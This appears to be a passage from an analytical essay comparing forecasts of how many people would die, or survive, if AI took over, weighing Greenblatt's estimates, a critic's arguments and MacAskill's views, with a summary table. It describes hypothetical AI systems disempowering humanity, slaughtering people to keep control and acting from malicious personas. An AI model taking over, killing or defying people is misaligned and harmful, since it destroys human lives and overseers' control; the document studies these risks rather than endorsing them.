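- a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%

The critic says this means a takeover would kill about 89% of humanity in expectation. That figure fits if the first two outcomes are takeovers, the third is not, and the second kills half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4)/37 is about 0.89. On this reading, the 63% is the chance that AI never takes over in a way that kills many people. It doesn't measure how often an AI would take over and then spare almost everyone, which Greenblatt thinks is fairly likely.

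The critic mainly argues that people would fight back if the oceans were about to boil, so either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. For billions to die merely as a side effect, the AI would have to disempower everyone almost instantly, and care just enough to do so without killing them but too little to mind killing them afterward. This argument is persuasive if the AI could still lose, but much less so if it took control first and the environmental damage came years later, when resistance would be hopeless.

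The critic also argues that societies protect people well until their defences fail, and then deaths can rise suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they run out of capacity, and an army protects civilians from massacre until it loses. This makes a middling death toll less likely during a war, though the critic gives no figures for how often it has happened in past wars.

The critic's third argument compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most such accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would do that. But nobody chooses how many people survive a crash, whereas an AI that builds shelters could pick any number from zero to eight billion. The Titanic seems a better comparison for such an AI, because somebody had decided beforehand how many lifeboats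 to carry. The lifeboats had places for about half the people on board, and about a third survived.

The last argument is that a rogue AI might not be rational. Today's models tend to defy people when they lapse into something like a hallucinating or malicious persona, and the critic expects some of this to carry over. An AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so badly set back its other aims. This raises the chance of extinction and makes it less likely that the AI would carefully calculate how many people to keep alive.

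Other people expect death tolls in the middle. One forecaster guessed, with low confidence, that deaths from a nuclear or biological conflict, a slaughter to keep control, or extreme environmental damage might centre on about a billion. For comparison, a war that killed the same share of people as the Second World War would kill about 300 million today. Someone else in that discussion thought a toll near a billion seemed less likely, since most scenarios they could imagine killed either millions or nearly everyone.

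### How little the forecasts say about a few thousand survivors

These forecasts differ in what they assume and in where they would put an outcome with five thousand survivors:

| Forecast | Condition | Estimate | Where five thousand survivors would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's notes | AI takeover | 25% chance of extinction | Survival |
| Greenblatt's critic | Takeover, on the reading above | 78% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant | The same category as extinction |
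| MacAskill | Human disempowerment | Perhaps 80% or more that the species continues past 2100 | Survival, if they last |
| Commenter on Soares's post, later estimate | AI takeover | 20% chance that over 99% die | The same category as extinction |

MacAskill's condition is broader than Greenblatt's. MacAskill thinks that in most cases where humans lose power, they are fairly comfortable with it, whereas Greenblatt excludes cases where AIs gain power through deals with humans that the AIs largely keep. MacAskill also recommended Greenblatt's notes as probably the best writing on expected deaths. The commenter in the last row appears to have been Greenblatt, so three of the four rows may reflect much the same thinking.

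If the commenter's earlier two-in-three chance of literal extinction in such cases still holds, the later 20% leaves about a 7% chance that some people, but fewer than 80 million, survive. That 7% would include scattered survivors of a war as well as people an AI had chosen to keep.

Greenblatt's original notes also imply a rough limit on how often industrial expansion would kill nearly everyone without causing extinction. In 10% of takeovers, it kills a high fraction of people but not everyone. Those cases contribute seven percentage points of expected deaths, so about 70% of people die in them on average. If a high fraction means at least half, nearly everyone could die in at most 40% of those cases, or 4% of all takeovers. He probably didn't intend his round numbers for such a calculation, but they suggest that he usually pictured a disaster short of extinction as leaving a billion or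 more people alive.
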